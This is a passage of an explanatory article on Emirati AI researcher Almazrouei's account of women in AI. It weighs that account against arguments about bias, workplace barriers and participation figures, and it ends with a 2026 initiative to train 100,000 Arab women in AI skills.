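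This is close to the official account. In August 2026, at another event run by the same organisers, the secretary-general of the UAE cabinet said women owe their prominent role to decades of support, according to Dubai Media Office's *Maryam Al Hammadi*. Almazrouei has good personal reasons to believe it, since she studied at Emirati universities and made her name at a state-funded institute. But a government event celebrating successful women is an unlikely place to criticize employers. No full transcript of her talk appears to be public, and a newspaper report of a long conversation leaves things out, so she may have said more.

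Together, the interview and the talk present a simple theory of how women enter AI, in which the state gives them the opportunity, they acquire the skills, and their success then helps the next generation. The idea of role models comes more from the series' format than from her reported words. In these remarks, she says little about employers and investors, who decide which qualified women get jobs and funding.

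### Her "firsts" and awards

Almazrouei is one of the speakers in a series called "First Emirati Woman", and her "first" is her doctorate in AI for wireless communication engineering and computer science. Khaleej Times calls her the first Emirati to hold one, while Emarat Al Youm makes the narrower claim that she is the first Emirati woman to do so.

People sometimes leave out the wireless engineering when describing her doctorate. An interviewee in Inc. Arabia, a business magazine, described her as a young Emirati "who got her PhD in AI". That is reasonable shorthand, but she was not the first Arab woman with an AI doctorate, as a reader might assume. Fatmah Baothman, a Saudi computer scientist, earned hers from the University of Huddersfield in England in 2003, for work on Arabic speech recognition. The World Economic Forum's *Fatmah Baothman* calls her "a true pioneer in artificial intelligence".

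Khaleej Times also reports that Almazrouei was the first Emirati elected to the worldwide steering board of the Wireless World Research Forum. This gets less attention than her doctorate, but it may be better evidence of her standing among wireless engineers.

Her honours as a woman in technology are mostly places on lists. Women in Tech's *Global Leadership* features her in the Global Leadership category of the organisation's Middle East and North Africa awards, but does not state that she won. Women in Tech also named her one of its 100 top speakers of 2023. According to a Constellation Research biography, she was also on a "Leading AI Women in the World" list. These honours show that she is well known, which is useful in a role model, but they are weak evidence about the quality of her research.

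A little evidence suggests that she is a role model in practice. The Inc. Arabia interviewee named her alongside Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Alessandra Sala, president of the organisation Women in AI. However, the interviewee already worked in AI, so this doesn't show that Almazrouei's example brought anyone into the field.

### Biased systems

Haifa Al Kaylani, a development economist who founded the Arab International Women's Forum in London in 2001, makes a different case for including women. She told The National in May 2026 that if developers build AI without Arab women, "it will encode the biases of the past into the technologies of the future". She thought there might be only five years to prevent this.

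For example, a bank might train lending software on 20 years of its own decisions, in which staff turned women down more often than men with similar finances. The software would learn to copy those decisions. Removing the applicant's sex from the records may not help, because the software can pick up on other details that tend to go with it, such as a career break to raise children.

A woman on the development team might be quicker to suspect the problem and test for it. But an all-female team would get the same result from the same records if nobody ran the test or the bank refused to act on it. Al Kaylani's argument therefore gives a reason to think mixed teams will notice more, but it doesn't guarantee that their systems will be fair. She also wants policy work on "algorithmic bias that disproportionately affects women", which could help whoever builds the software.

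Almazrouei included fairness in her 2022 list of qualities for AI, and the Falcon paper acknowledged the problem of social bias. But in her known remarks she does not connect bias with how few women build AI systems, so it is unclear whether she agrees with Al Kaylani.

The next generation of leaders at TII has come closer to doing so. In *Women in AI is a strategic advantage for UAE*, an article for Emirati Women's Day, the institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, asks who is "building the systems that will shape our society". Like Almazrouei, she credits the country's leadership with putting women at the centre of its plans.

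### Barriers to work

Al Kaylani is also more specific about what holds women back. She wants women who found technology companies to have better access to capital. She told The National that women in some Arab countries still cannot sign a lease, secure a loan, register a business or travel on the same terms as men. She also notes that in many Arab countries more women than men go to university, but fewer have jobs.

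That gap is hard to explain mainly by a lack of skills. If a lack of education were the main obstacle, women who finish university should find work at about the same rate as men. Advice to keep learning may still be good for an individual graduate, since better qualifications improve her chances, but it will do little about an employer who prefers men or a law that makes it harder to start a company.

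Al Kaylani was talking about the whole region, though, not just the UAE as Almazrouei was, and the two largely agree on the UAE. In November 2026, Al Kaylani praised the country as a leader in empowering Arab women, while calling for stronger links between universities and industry (Al Nowais, 2026, *UAE leads the way in empowering Arab women, says international advocate*).

Emirati women do discuss workplace barriers in the national press. In Gulf News' *Male-dominated tech sector should value women’s contributions equally, the researchers say*, Dr Ketait, an Emirati woman from Abu Dhabi's AI university, called for action on unconscious bias and equal opportunities for women in leadership. She wanted employers to set up mentoring programmes and promote equality. These requests are modest, but they place some of the responsibility on employers, which Almazrouei's reported remarks do not.

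### How many women work in AI?

Fewer than one in four of the people who design AI systems worldwide are women, according to *EU Delegation and Higher Colleges of Technology Inspire Female Leadership in AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *Inspiring women in AI*, from the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, puts the share at fewer than one in three, but it counts everyone working in the sector. The two figures are compatible if women are more common in AI jobs that don't involve designing the systems. Both pages are undated, so their figures are only rough guides to the current share.

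The most relevant figures for the UAE come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), where Ketait studied. In March 2024, 28% of its students were women, and it had five full-time female faculty members and 40 female researchers, according to MBZUAI's *Celebrating ‘inspiration’ and ‘inclusion’ for International Women’s Day* (2024). The percentage covers all students, not only Emiratis, and figures from one specialised university can't be generalised to the whole country.

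Still, the contrast with education in general is striking. More than 95% of Emirati women can read and write and three-quarters go on to university, according to Al Hassan's *Emirati women are shaping the future in the age of AI* (2025). These figures support Almazrouei's view that the country has opened education to women. They also suggest that getting Emirati women into university is no longer the main difficulty, and that it is more useful to ask what they study and where they work afterwards.

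Women make up 60% of the staff at the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, according to Al Bayan's *60 % من كفاءات مؤسسة دبي للمستقبل نساء* (2026). The figure covers all jobs at one organisation, so it is weak evidence of how many women work in AI.

The National puts the female labour force in the Middle East and North Africa at about 20%, compared with a world average of 50%. This presumably means the share of women who have or are seeking work of any kind. None of these figures shows how many women work in AI in the UAE or in the Arab states as a whole, so they cannot confirm or refute Almazrouei's claim about equal participation.

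### 100,000 Arab Women in AI

The largest recent effort to change those numbers began the same week that Almazrouei's museum talk was reported. On 20 November 2026, the UAE's Artificial Intelligence Office, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Women in AI announced a plan to teach AI skills to 100,000 women in 20 Arab countries over three years. They launched it at a Dubai forum hosted by the Dubai Future Foundation, as Al Bayan's *مبادرة لتمكين 100 ألف امرأة عربية في 20 دولة خلال 3 سنوات* (2026) reported.

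The programme offers technical and practical training, supports women who want to start or expand companies that use advanced technology, and develops policies and institutions that make it easier for women to take part in the AI economy. The organisers want these three parts to work together, so that training leads to jobs and investment. The programme is broader than Almazrouei's advice to young women and comes closer to the problems Al Kaylani described, because a trained woman may still need an investor or a change in the rules.

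Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, made a milder version of Al Kaylani's point, saying that the people who develop AI and the variety of their experience shape its future. Maryam Al Mansoori, who heads capacity building at the AI Office, said that empowering women starts with access to learning and specialised training, but also requires an environment where they can progress.

The target works out at about 33,000 women a year, or 5,000 per country over the whole period. The yearly figure is more than three times the 2025 target of ITU's AI Skills Coalition. How much the new programme achieves will depend on what counts as training. An online course of a few hours could reach 100,000 women fairly cheaply, but few would become AI engineers as a result. The number who go on to find AI jobs or raise money for a company would be a better measure.

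Almazrouei has no known part in the programme. She leads none of the three partners that Al Bayan lists, and the same three appear in Emarat Al Youm's *مكتب الذكاء الاصطناعي يطلق مبادرة لتمكين 100 ألف امرأة عربية* (2026), which carried the state news agency's report, and TradeArabia's *New initiative to empower 100,000 Arab women in AI* (2026). Women in AI is a separate organisation from the "Women in AI and Science" community that she was starting in 2022.
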